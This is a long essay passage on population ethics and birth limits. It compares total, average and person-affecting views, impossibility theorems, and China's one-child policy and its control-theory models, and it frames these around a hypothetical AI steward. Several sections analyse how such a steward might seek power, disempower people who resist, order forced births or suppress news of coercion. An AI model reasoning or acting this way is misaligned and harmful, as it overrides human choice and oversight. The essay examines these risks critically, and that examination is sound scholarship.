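Suppose that ten of the 100 couples belong to a religious community in which six children are normal. They would need 60 of the 200 entitlements, leaving about 1.6 for each of the other couples. Even if the price stayed at 10,000, each of the ten couples would have to pay 40,000. The limit's justification is neutral if it exists to protect the wells, but not if the steward chose it to stop the community from growing. Even with a neutral justification, the limit burdens this community far more heavily than anyone else.

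The effects can also differ between religions. Boulding's plan let people give away entitlements as well as sell them, so nuns in a Catholic parish could give theirs to its large families. A sect in which everyone marries would have none to spare. When births must rise, the sect would earn 80,000 for each family of six. A nun would owe 40,000 for having no children if the scheme covered single women on the same terms.

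Defenders of neutral justification can accept all this, since other expensive commitments also cost their holders more. But some of them defend neutrality on the ground that people's deepest convictions are part of who they are, and for the same reason it seems to matter if people can't afford to fulfil a religious duty. Giving the community more entitlements would ease the burden, but it would leave fewer births for everyone else, and someone would have to decide who wanted a sixth child for sufficiently religious reasons.

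## Whether more people would be better: total, average and rival views

Tradable birth entitlements require a population target, and setting one requires some view of how many people there ought to be. Resource limits settle part of the question, because a population that runs out of water is too large on any view. They don't settle whether 5 billion people living very well would be better than 15 billion living fairly well. Philosophers have several rules for comparing such outcomes, and each has implications that most people find hard to accept. A neutral steward would try not to rely on any of these rules, but a steward that set out to make the world as good as possible would have to choose one of them.

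### Four rules for comparing populations

Each rule starts from lifetime welfare, a measure of how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. Zero is the boundary between lives that are worth living and lives that are not. The population includes everyone who ever lives, not just those alive at one moment. The philosopher Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main rules, which come to this:

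| View | Value of an outcome | When an extra life is an improvement, if nobody else gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Number of people × average welfare | When its welfare is above zero |
| Average | Average welfare | When its welfare is above the average |
| Critical-level | Number of people × (average welfare − critical level) | When its welfare is above the critical level |
| Person-affecting | Total welfare of those who will exist whichever option the steward chooses | Never |

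The person-affecting view in the table is one of several. Philosophers call it necessitarianism because it counts only people whose existence does not depend on the choice.

Variable-value views are one compromise. They multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population but levels off, so they resemble the total view when there are few people and the average view when there are many.

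### One planet under all four rules

Suppose a planet's resources could support 100 billion people at the level of consumption where life is barely worth living. If N billion people share the resources equally, each consumes 100/N times that level. Let a person's welfare be the natural logarithm of this multiple:

welfare = ln(100/N).

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, about 0.69, so an extra meal adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's.

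| Population (billions) | Consumption (multiple of the minimum) | Welfare per person | Total view | Critical-level view (level of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 8.3 | 12 | 2.5 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| 13.5 | 7.4 | 2 | 27.1 | **13.5** |
| 36.8 | 2.7 | 1 | **36.8** | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

An extra person adds their own welfare to the total. To make room, everyone else gives up a fraction 1/N of their consumption, and these losses always add up to 1 unit of welfare. On the total view, population growth is therefore an improvement until a newcomer's welfare falls to 1, which happens at 100/e billion people, or about 36.8 billion. With a critical level of 1, growth should stop when welfare falls to 2, at 100/e² billion people, or about 13.5 billion.

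On the average view, the best population is as small as possible, because every newcomer lowers average happiness. On the person-affecting view, a newcomer's own happiness does not count, and each newcomer leaves fewer resources for the 8.3 billion people already alive. The best number of newcomers is therefore zero, unless existing people want children or will need newcomers to look after them.

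Increasing the population from 8.3 to 36.8 billion would cut each person's consumption by 77%, but on the total view this would be a great improvement. If an invention then doubled the planet's resources, the best population on the total view would double to 73.6 billion, and each person's welfare would stay at 1. In this model, a steward that held the total view would use all material progress to support more people rather than to improve their lives.

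The answers also depend on numbers that nobody knows how to measure. A critical level of 1.49 would make 8.3 billion the ideal population, and other levels would justify anything from almost nobody to 36.8 billion. The total view needs no critical level, but it does depend on where zero is set, the point above which a life is worth living. If people needed only half as much as the steward had assumed for their lives to be worth living, the ideal population would double.

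### When a larger population makes everyone richer

The argument so far treats people only as consumers. They also have ideas that everyone can use, and they share fixed costs, since a vaccine costs as much to develop for a million patients as for a billion. Eden and Kuruc find that larger populations have higher incomes per person. On the average view, population growth would then be desirable instead, for as long as the estimate held.

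It probably would not hold forever. Suppose instead that a population of N billion can use only N²/(N² + 25) of the planet's resources, because small populations have too few inventors, specialists and customers.

| Population (billions) | Usable share of resources | Welfare if all resources are usable | Welfare with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.0 | **2.3** |
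| 10 | 80% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 36.8 | 98% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best population on the average view is now 5 billion. On the total view it rises only from 36.8 to 37.4 billion, because populations that large can already use nearly all the resources. Evidence about ideas and fixed costs therefore matters much more to someone who holds the average view. The 5 billion figure depends on the assumption that 5 billion people are enough to use half the resources. If it took 20 billion, the best population on the average view would be 20 billion.

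### How small improvements lead to a vast, poor population

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) founded much of this field, showed that one can reach conclusions like the total view's without assuming it. His Mere Addition Paradox compares three populations:

- **A:** 10 billion people with a welfare of 10.
- **A+:** the same 10 billion people, still at 10, plus another 10 billion on a distant continent at 4.
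- **B:** 20 billion people, all at 8.

A+ does not seem worse than A, because nobody has lost anything and the extra people are glad to be alive. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. So B seems better than A, even though everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

We can repeat the same steps starting from B. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth, so after twenty rounds there are about 10 quadrillion people with a welfare of 0.12.

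Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), it is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this directly, since enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed sum.

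The planet in the model never reaches the Repugnant Conclusion. Even at the total view's optimum, people consume 2.7 times the minimum, because spreading resources more thinly would lower total welfare. The Repugnant Conclusion compares imaginable populations, whether or not any planet could feed them. But a steward choosing between 8.3 billion people with a welfare of 2.5 each and 36.8 billion with a welfare of 1 each would face a milder version of it.

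Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves reports that Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer attribute the feeling of repugnance to bias. A common suggestion is that people cannot grasp very large numbers. Parfit (2016) replied that even if people cannot picture the numbers, they can understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones.

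The economist who blogs as John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, rejects the idea that utility is a quantity in people's heads that anyone can add up. He regards utilitarianism as a theory of how a community should distribute its resources, and utility as a device for comparing distributions. A steward who accepted this view would not create people just to raise total utility. But the view gives little guidance when the policy itself determines who will be in the community. Parfit also thought that outcomes can be better or worse without being better or worse for particular people, because otherwise a world full of suffering would be no worse than a world of very good lives.

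### The average view and critical levels

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has a result that many find worse. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) gives an example that starts with ten people at a welfare of 10. Adding 100 people whose lives are worth living, at a welfare of 1, lowers the average to 1.8. Adding one person whose life is not worth living, at −1, lowers it only to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the one person whose life is not worth living than the 100 people whose lives are. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

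The average view also goes wrong when everyone is suffering. If ten people each have a welfare of −10, adding an eleventh at −9 raises the average, so on the average view, creating one more person in agony is an improvement.

The average view also makes the value of a birth today depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived, because everyone who ever lives counts towards the average. In the planet model, suppose 120 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 0.5, and the steward is choosing the size of one more generation. The average over all of history is then highest with about 19 billion people in that generation, because adding many fairly good lives raises a low average. Tarsney and Thomas prove a general result of this kind in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). When enough people exist whom the choice does not affect, the average view and many similar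 views rank options almost as some additive view would, where an additive view sums a value for each life. For the average view, the past average works like a critical level. Someone who adopts the average view to avoid favouring a large population may therefore still have to favour one.

The critical-level view has both problems in weaker forms. With a critical level of 1, adding 100 people at 0.5 counts as a loss of 50, but adding one person at −10 as a loss of only 11. The view also implies that enough people just above the critical level would be better than any number of people with wonderful lives. Greaves points out that if the level is low, this implication is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion. If the level is high, the view implies that creating many people with good lives is bad, and sometimes worse than creating tormented people.

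*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* discusses a variant that replaces the single critical level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. On the planet, one way to apply a range from 0 to 1 is to call one population better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. Any population from 13.5 to 36.8 billion is then acceptable, since no alternative is better at every level, but 8.3 billion is still too small.

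### People who might never exist

Many people think all these views wrongly treat a possible person's happiness as a reason to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

It is hard to turn this into a consistent rule. The simplest version is that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. But a couple might have a child with a fairly good life, at welfare level 5, or give the same child a much better life, at level 100. If each outcome is exactly as good as having no child, the two are equally good, which is absurd. Greaves credits this argument to John Broome.

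A rule that counts only people who will exist whatever the steward does runs into the non-identity problem. Suppose a steward can either let farmers exhaust the soil or make them conserve it. The choice affects where people live and work, whom they meet and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later is a different person, because it grows from a different egg and sperm. After two centuries, the two policies have produced entirely different populations, say 5 billion people at welfare level 1 under exhaustion and 5 billion others at level 3 under conservation. The people at level 1 cannot complain that conservation would have been better for them, because they would never have existed. Nobody alive by then exists in both futures, so the rule ranks the futures as equal. Yet the future with conservation is plainly better, as the total, average and critical-level views all imply.

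This raises a difficulty for anyone who defends birth limits as a benefit to future generations. A limit changes who is born, so most of the people who would enjoy a less crowded planet in the distant future would not have existed without it. To show that the limit makes things better, its defenders must compare overall outcomes, not just effects on particular people. Gheaus's argument from duties to living children avoids this difficulty.

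Narveson's slogan also covers only the first of two beliefs that most people hold. They think a couple has no duty to have a child who would be happy, but does have a duty not to have one who would suffer terribly throughout life. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry. It is hard to justify, because if future suffering is a reason against creating someone, future happiness seems to be a reason in favour.

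One proposal measures how far each person who exists falls short of the best life they could have had, and ranks outcomes with a smaller total shortfall as better. A child who is never conceived has no shortfall, however happy they would have been, while a child with a welfare of −10 has a shortfall of 10 if never existing counts as zero. But suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 80, or move to another town and have the same child with a welfare of 90. Under this rule, having the child at 80 is worse than having no child, merely because the child could have been happier. The rule also cannot rank the soil policies without a way of matching people in one future with people in the other.

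The asymmetry becomes dangerous if a steward applies it to large populations. In any large generation, some people will have lives that are not worth living. If their suffering counts against creating the generation and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, the best policy is to stop all births. Supporters can get a more sensible result by saying that happiness can offset suffering without being a reason to create anyone, but they still have to explain why it can offset suffering if it gives no reason to create people.

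### Why no theory keeps every intuition

Parfit hoped that someone would eventually find a satisfactory theory, which he called Theory X. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking of populations by welfare that satisfies three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counter-intuitive implications. Another way to put this is that every complete ranking must accept at least one of six unwelcome claims:

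| Claim | What it says |
|---|---|
| Repugnant Conclusion | Enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of very good ones |
| Sadistic Conclusion | It can be better to add a few tormented people than many people with lives worth living |
| Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | A population can be better than an equal one of the same size despite having less welfare and more inequality |
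| Anti-Dominance | A population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier |
| Anti-Addition | It can be bad to add some people but better to add a larger number who are even worse off |
| Extreme Priority | No number of wonderful new lives can outweigh one person's slight fall from just above zero to just below it |

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reports a simpler theorem from Arrhenius's later work. It has four conditions:

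- **Quality:** at least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone better off while adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** for any well-off group, there is some larger, worse-off group such that levelling both to a given welfare in between is at least as good as leaving them unequal.
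- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Each condition seems obvious alone. A numerical example shows why they conflict:

| Population | Why it is no worse than the one above |
|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | |
| The same people at 101, plus 990 billion at 1 | Dominance Addition |
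| 1,000 billion people at 2 | Inequality Aversion (the total is the same and everyone is equal) |
| 1,000 billion people at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance (this one is strictly better) |

The last population is therefore better than the first. But a welfare of 3 is still very low, so Quality implies that the first population, or one like it, is at least as good as the last. The argument works for any starting population, so no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

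Every theory must violate at least one of the conditions. The total view violates Quality. The average view violates Dominance Addition, as does the critical-level view if its level is high. Theodore Sider devised a view that violates Inequality Aversion by giving the most weight to the happiest people. If Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20, bringing both to 60 makes things worse under this view. Sider offered it only to show that such a theory was possible. Greaves notes that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives avoids the contradiction in every known theorem of this kind. Refusing to call outcomes better or worse does not avoid the problem, because Arrhenius has proved similar theorems about which option a person ought to choose.

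In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors published a joint statement in *Utilitas*, which one of them, Dean Spears, summarised in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the main aim of research. Some agreed because they think the conclusion is true, others because they think it would matter little if it were, and others because they think it makes no sense. Critics commenting on the summary objected that the statement gave few new arguments and relied on the signatories' reputations. That seems fair, and nobody surveyed the rest of the field. Still, the statement shows that a steward could not simply assume that experts reject the total view.

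Sakamoto's paper shows how hard it is to find a better compromise. Its formula avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions while treating people alike, favouring transfers from the better-off to the worse-off and counting any gain that costs nobody anything as an improvement. In a simplified form:

value = total welfare, squeezed so that it never exceeds a cap + geometric mean of everyone's welfare.

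The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's welfare levels, and the formula sets it to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. With a cap of 5, a vast population at 0.1 can never score more than 5.1, while a population with everyone at 10 scores more than 10, so the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding miserable people never scores higher than adding happy ones, because misery lowers the first term and reduces the second to zero.

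But suppose trillions of people each have a welfare of 10, which gives a score of nearly 15. Adding one person with a welfare of zero reduces the geometric mean to zero and the score to 5. A steward using this formula would go to enormous lengths to prevent a single birth that might turn out badly. Sakamoto calls the escape superficial. He proves that no continuous ranking that respects equality and efficiency can avoid both conclusions in a slightly stronger form, provided it allows at least one case where an extra life makes no difference.

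### Whether a powerful AI should have a fixed objective

Eckersley applies these theorems to AI. If every complete ranking of outcomes violates some strong moral conviction, a powerful AI that follows such a ranking will act against that conviction whenever the ranking requires it. Learning the ranking from human feedback would not help, because the result would still be a complete ranking. He therefore thinks high-stakes systems should have objectives that leave some comparisons undecided.

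He works out that at least two comparisons in the four-step argument above must stay undecided, because if only one were open, the other three would settle it. An AI could instead assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For an argument with *n* steps, that minimum is 1/*n*.

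Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their goals will try to disempower only those who threaten many different goals. A steward sure of the ideal population would plausibly see people who resisted as obstacles. But an unsure steward might still want power to keep its options open.

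Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, reply that the theorems do not apply if the ranking takes account of the mental states of the people making it. Most people recoil from a huge population with poor lives, and a ranking that counted this reaction would rank that outcome lower. The ranking could also depend on the starting point, since people in a huge, poor population might recoil from a move to a small, rich one that could involve mass death. This approach technically avoids the theorems, and it sensibly takes account of how a population changes as well as its final size. But the ranking would change whenever people's feelings did, so a steward could improve its score by changing those feelings.

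Uncertainty may also restrain a steward less than Eckersley hopes. Greaves and Ord point out that the expansion of humanity is extremely important on the total view but hardly matters on the average view. If a steward weights the value each theory assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is true, the total view can determine its choice even at a low probability, because trillions of lives are at stake on that view. An objective that left comparisons undecided would avoid this only if the steward did not then use the same weighting to settle them. The steward could instead leave the decision to people, which is one of several responses Eckersley suggests.

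### Geruso and Spears's case for more people

The strongest recent case for a larger population depends much less on the total view than one might expect. Geruso and Spears set population ethics aside in their chapter and argue mainly that a small humanity would be poorer and more vulnerable. If world fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, annual births would fall from about 140 million to below 10 million by 2445, a level last seen around 800 BCE. At 1.2 children per woman, births would fall that low by 2280.

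They do not expect a natural recovery. In the 27 countries with good records where average lifetime births per woman have fallen below 1.9, the average has never risen back above 2. The record is short compared with the centuries they discuss, but it gives no reason to expect fertility to settle at replacement.

They argue that a larger population can more easily fund protection against disasters. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether 10 billion or 10 million people are in danger. If incomes were equal, a 0.1% tax on the larger population would raise twice as much as a 50% tax on the smaller one. They also argue that fewer people would mean less specialization and fewer new ideas. Spears made a related point about demand in an interview with the economics commentator Pethokoukis, saying that a baker bakes a whole pie only because enough people want slices, even though people think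 of others as eating their slice.

Geruso and Spears infer that a larger population is likely to be better off on average as well as in total, so there is no need to choose between numbers and quality of life. In the planet model with its limit on usable resources, average welfare rises with population only up to 5 billion people and falls beyond that. Their claim is therefore most convincing as a warning about shrinking to a few hundred million people, and much less so as a reason to prefer 10 billion to 8 billion.

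How serious the loss of people would be also depends on AI's role in research. Spears told Pethokoukis that the loss would be more serious if AI made each scientist more productive. This argument would not apply to a steward that did nearly all the research itself.

Armstrong (2024), in *What if there were far fewer people?*, doubts the case more broadly. He asks why slower growth must mean lower welfare, notes that nobody is wronged by never being born, and thinks that fewer people would leave more room for other species. There are an estimated 3.5 trillion fish, so humanity matters more than all fish combined only if one person matters more than several hundred fish. If animals' welfare counts, even the total view might favour fewer humans, although this depends on whether wild animals' lives are worth living.

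Armstrong also mocks the worry that a smaller population would mean missing out on Mozarts. In the comments on his essay, the philosopher Paula Casal argues that genius depends more on opportunity than on numbers, and that lower birth rates will free more women to use their talents. Others point to the achievements of small places such as classical Athens. These are good reasons to educate people before trying to create more of them. If only a tenth of talented people now have the chance to do research, giving it to all of them would add as many researchers as a tenfold increase in population. But that gain can happen only once, and it would not protect a population that kept shrinking.

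Spears holds that good lives are valuable in themselves, so a world with more of them contains more good. But he told Pethokoukis that it isn't his place to tell people they are wrong to have few or no children. He and Geruso want society to share the burdens of parenthood, and they condemn coercing people to have either more or fewer children. A public health colleague warned them that supporters of repression would use arguments like theirs as cover, and they took the warning seriously.

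Geruso and Spears's economic reasoning doesn't by itself rule out compelling people to have children. They describe births as having benefits for others that parents don't take into account, which reverses Hardin's argument that herders sharing a pasture ignore the harm they do to each other. Economists usually recommend subsidizing activities that benefit others, but a fine for not doing them can create the same incentive. Geruso and Spears need a moral claim about how to treat people to explain why society may help parents but may not compel anyone to become one.

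### Why a better outcome may not justify force

A theory of population value ranks outcomes but does not determine what anyone may do to bring about the best one. Greaves points out that even if an extra happy person makes the world better, nobody need have a duty to have a child. Many moral theories allow people to give special weight to their own lives, and many forbid certain acts even when those acts would lead to better results.

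A steward that ignored this gap could order compulsory births. In the original planet model, with 8.3 billion people, a newborn would have a welfare of about 2.49 and everyone else together would lose 1, so the total would rise by 1.49. If the steward forced a woman to have the child, the total would still rise unless the ordeal reduced her welfare by more than 1.49, which is 60% of all the good in her life. If each forced birth reduced the mother's welfare by 0.5, the steward would keep ordering them until the population reached about 22 billion.

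Other views share the total view's problem. With a critical level of 1, a forced birth would still be an improvement if it lowered the mother's welfare by less than 0.49. A steward that maximised average welfare on the same planet would sterilise people instead, because each newcomer would lower the average. Even on the person-affecting view, forced births could be an improvement if the children grew up to look after enough of the people already alive. Replacing one theory of value with another changes whom the steward would coerce and whether it would force or prevent births, but it does not rule out coercion.

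A defender of the total view could answer that coercion in practice does far more harm than the mother's loss alone. It causes fear and resistance, and children whose parents never wanted them may have worse lives. If these harms are counted, the steward might never order a birth. But a steward with enough power could reduce them, for example by raising the children itself or by suppressing news of the policy, so the woman's protection would depend on how limited the steward's abilities were.

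Permission to refuse would not protect her either. A moral theory might allow her to decline to have a child and also allow the steward to force her, just as the rules of football allow one player to keep the ball and another to take it. She needs a rule that forbids the steward from forcing her, even when doing so would make the world better.

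## China's birth limits and the role of computer models

From the 1970s, China's government limited how many children couples could have, and it accepted no rule against coercing women for the common good. Around 1980, a missile scientist presented the government with an ideal population size and a calculated way to reach it. This is the closest real parallel to an AI steward with a population target, although the data were poor and the officials answered only to their superiors.

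### From three children to one

In 1957 Mao Zedong complained that China had plans for making cloth, tables and steel but none for making people, and suggested a ministry of birth control. Birth planning became compulsory after 1970, while Mao was still in power, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015). In 1971 the cabinet set out to cut population growth from 2.5% a year to 1% in the cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975. The campaign's slogan was "later, longer, fewer". Women had to wait until 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the villages, and couples had to leave at least four years between births. The government then tightened the limit on the number of children and later loosened it in stages.

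| Period | Children allowed |
|---|---|
| 1970s | Two in cities, three in the countryside |
| 1980 to 1984 | One for nearly all Han couples (the ethnic majority) |
| 1984 to 2013 | One in cities; in most rural areas, a second if the first was a girl |
| 2014 to 2015 | Two if either parent was an only child |
| 2016 to 2021 | Two |
| Since 2021 | Three, with no penalty for having more |

In September 1980 China's leaders defended the one-child limit in an open letter to Communist Party members. They warned that the population could otherwise reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century (White 2016, *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*).

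Villagers had practical reasons to resist the birth limit. Children worked on the farm, and parents could rely only on a son to support them in old age, because a daughter joined her husband's family. Some women left their villages until they had given birth, some families bribed officials for permits, and some villagers attacked or killed the officials who enforced the limit. In late 1982 the government responded with a sterilization drive. According to Whyte and colleagues, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilizations and 14.4 million abortions in 1983. The government relaxed the rural limit in 1984, after widespread resistance and reports that parents were killing newborn girls.

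### Permits, penalties and promotions

Each city, county and village received a quota of births, and a couple needed a permit to have a child legally. Women had regular gynaecological examinations, and officials pressed those with unauthorized pregnancies to have abortions. In some villages medical teams arrived without warning, and officials forced women onto trucks and took them away for surgery.

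Many of these controls were older than the one-child rule. Whyte and colleagues describe factories in the 1970s that had quotas for babies as well as goods. A woman without an allotment was not supposed to become pregnant, even if she had fewer than two children. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's contraception and menstrual cycles. They also threatened to deny household registration to an extra child, which would cut the child off from ration coupons and schooling.

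*Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a research brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, describes the penalties used in Chinese cities in the 1980s. Fines could take up to 70% of a monthly salary, and parents employed by state firms could lose their jobs or their chance of promotion. Subsidized public schools refused children born above the quota. Rural parents usually paid a single fine. The school ban penalized the child, and De la Croix and Gosseries later insisted that penalties for unlicensed births must not fall on the child.

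Officials whose communities exceeded the birth quota could be demoted. Around 1991 the government added what became known as the one-veto rule, under which an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or even their post, however well the local economy had done.

Such incentives reward officials for whatever their superiors can count. During the 1983 drive, officials had sterilization targets, and White reports that they forced the operation on many women who had finished having children long before and were already using contraception. Those operations must have prevented very few births.

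### The engineers' model

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a missile, towards a target. *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, a mid-1970s paper by the Dutch mathematicians Olsder and Strijbos, applied it to an overpopulated country. The state of the system is the number of people at each age, the control is the number of births per year, and the aim is to reach a chosen smaller population as fast as possible.

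The model rests on an equation for ageing. Everyone who is 30 this year will be 31 next year or dead, so

number aged *r* + 1 next year = number aged *r* this year − deaths among them.

Let *p*(*t*, *r*) be the number of people aged *r* at time *t*, and let *μ*(*r*) be the death rate at that age. If the steps are infinitely small instead of a year long, the rule becomes

∂*p*/∂*t* + ∂*p*/∂*r* = −*μ*(*r*)*p*.

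The first term is how fast the number of people of a given age is changing. The second is how much that number differs from one age to the next at a given moment. Without migration, people enter the model only at age zero, so *p*(*t*, 0) = *u*(*t*), where *u* is the number of births per year that the planner chooses.

With no further conditions, the planner simply cuts births at once to the level that would sustain the target population, then waits one full lifespan for everyone born earlier to die. Since this could leave too few workers, Olsder and Strijbos require people of working age to make up at least a set share of the population at all times.

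Their first example, which they admit is not very realistic, assumes that everyone lives to the maximum age and that everyone in the first half of life is a worker, including babies. Workers must make up at least a third of the population. If the maximum age is 80 and the planner has 160 years, the population can shrink to no less than an eighth of its original size. One way to reach that limit is to halve births immediately, then again at years 40 and 80.

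In China, Song Jian, a control theorist who helped design the country's submarine-launched missiles, did this kind of work. Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who studied the policy's origins, explains in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) that defence scientists had an advantage because most of them kept working while Mao all but destroyed sociology and demography. In Ridley's popular account, Song learned about the Dutch approach over a beer with Olsder in Helsinki in 1978. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, an essay, questions how much Western scientists influenced the policy.

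In Song's version the planner controls the number of children per woman, so births also depend on how many women are of childbearing age. His group concluded that China's ideal population in 100 years would be 650 to 700 million, about two thirds of the country's population of one billion at the time. The best path, it concluded, was to reach one child per couple by 1985, stay there for 20 to 40 years, and then slowly return to replacement fertility.

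To see how such a path affects the workforce, suppose a country has 100 million young people, 100 million workers and 100 million old people. One generation has one child per couple, and later generations have two.

| Years from the start | Young | Working | Old | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| 30 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| 60 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25% |
| 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 33% |

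A planner who required workers to make up at least 30% of the population would have had to reject this path.

Song's group also projected that without drastic limits, China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, point out that the projection assumed three children per woman for a hundred years. Song's *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women* puts China's replacement rate at 2.17. At three children per woman, each generation would be 1.38 times as large as the last, so births would multiply by about 3.6 over four generations. At 2.3 children, births would grow by only a quarter over the same period. Fertility had already fallen below three by the end of the 1970s.

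The figure of three came from a 1975 survey. Song and a co-author later acknowledged that the true rate that year was about 3.6, but wrote that the difference had no effect on the projection. Using 3.6 would have doubled the result over four generations.

The models left out most of what went wrong:

- Olsder and Strijbos set aside the social and political problems of controlling births, as well as migration. They also included no minimum level of fertility.
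- Births were a quantity for the planner to set, so no parents hid a pregnancy, preferred a son or changed their minds about how many children they wanted.
- Surgery, fear and lost children did not count as costs.
- Control theory finds the best route to a target but does not show that the target is a good one. Law & Liberty reports that Song built his assumptions from alarmist Western books such as *The Population Bomb*.
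- The data were also "faulty and inadequate", in White's words.

### Whether the model or the Party decided

Greenhalgh holds that science of this kind drove the policy. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she writes that the policy rested on two ideas, that China faced a population crisis and that one child per couple was the only solution. She traces both to scientists influenced by the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* warned that growth would reach the Earth's limits within a century. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that the resources and self-confidence of defence science enabled Song to persuade China's leaders that they had no alternative.

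Liang Zhongtang, who criticized the policy from inside the system, saw Song impress people at a conference in Chengdu. He told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a hundred years of population figures within an hour, and that even the director of the government's family planning office was absorbed. Hardly anyone in China had a computer at the time.

Yet Liang thinks Greenhalgh overstates Song's influence. Feng Wang, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu agree, arguing that the idea of a one-child limit came from Party leaders and that scientists supplied evidence for it. The dates support them, since the leaders began considering the limit in 1978, before Song's projections appeared. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) says that Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed it in 1979 with Deng Xiaoping's endorsement.

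Deng's government also had a reason to want fewer people regardless of the model. It had promised to raise output per person to $1,000 by 2000, a goal it later cut to $800. The same total output that came to $800 per person for 1.2 billion people would come to only $640 per person for 1.5 billion.

The critics are probably right about where the idea came from, but the model may still have made the policy stricter. Some leaders doubted that a universal limit was feasible, and according to the Taipei Times piece they decided to implement it only after Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned of a population of 4.26 billion. The nearly universal limit lasted about four years before a milder rural rule replaced it. China might have adopted that milder rule without any model. If so, Song's influence was greatest during those four years, which included the sterilization drive. Whyte and colleagues,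 who share the critics' view, concede that the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear.

Better science might not have changed China's policy if leaders had already chosen it. A 1985 study by John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh found that a limit of two well-spaced children could have brought China close to replacement fertility. *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) describes a government pilot of such a rule, which began in the mid-1980s and let rural couples in selected counties have two children if they followed rules on timing. The pilot was popular and had good demographic and social results, but leaders repeatedly declined to extend it until 2015. Wang, Gu and Cai argue in *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (2016) that the change came at least a decade late.

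### How far the limits reduced births

China's total fertility rate fell from nearly 6 in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, and to perhaps 1.4 or 1.5 by the mid-2010s. Whyte and colleagues calculate that as much as three quarters of the decline came before the one-child policy. Fertility then fluctuated for most of the 1980s, and a sustained decline resumed only towards the decade's end.

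Coercion may still have reduced births. Whyte and colleagues think compulsory limits were the main cause of the steep fall in fertility in the 1970s, and Chen and Huang, in *The power of the government*, also stress the role of the family planning agencies that provinces set up between 1969 and 1975. But other conditions also favoured smaller families. Wang, Cai and colleagues show that China's fertility in 1976 was close to the level that worldwide data would predict from its child mortality and girls' schooling. Fewer children were dying, so parents could have fewer births and still have as many surviving children.

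To isolate the effect of the one-child rule, the economists Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi compared Han women with women from ethnic minorities, most of whom could have at least two children in the 1980s. Their 2025 study, which SCCEI summarizes, used data on nearly 4 million women from the 1982 and 1990 censuses. If education, prices and city life affected similar Han and minority women in the same way, any extra fall in fertility among the Han is the effect of the policy.

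The share of women with at least two children fell 28.7 percentage points, from 95.5% to 66.8%. In the 1990 census, about 67% of Han women had a second child, while 78% of comparable minority women did. That 11-point gap equals about 38% of the total drop.

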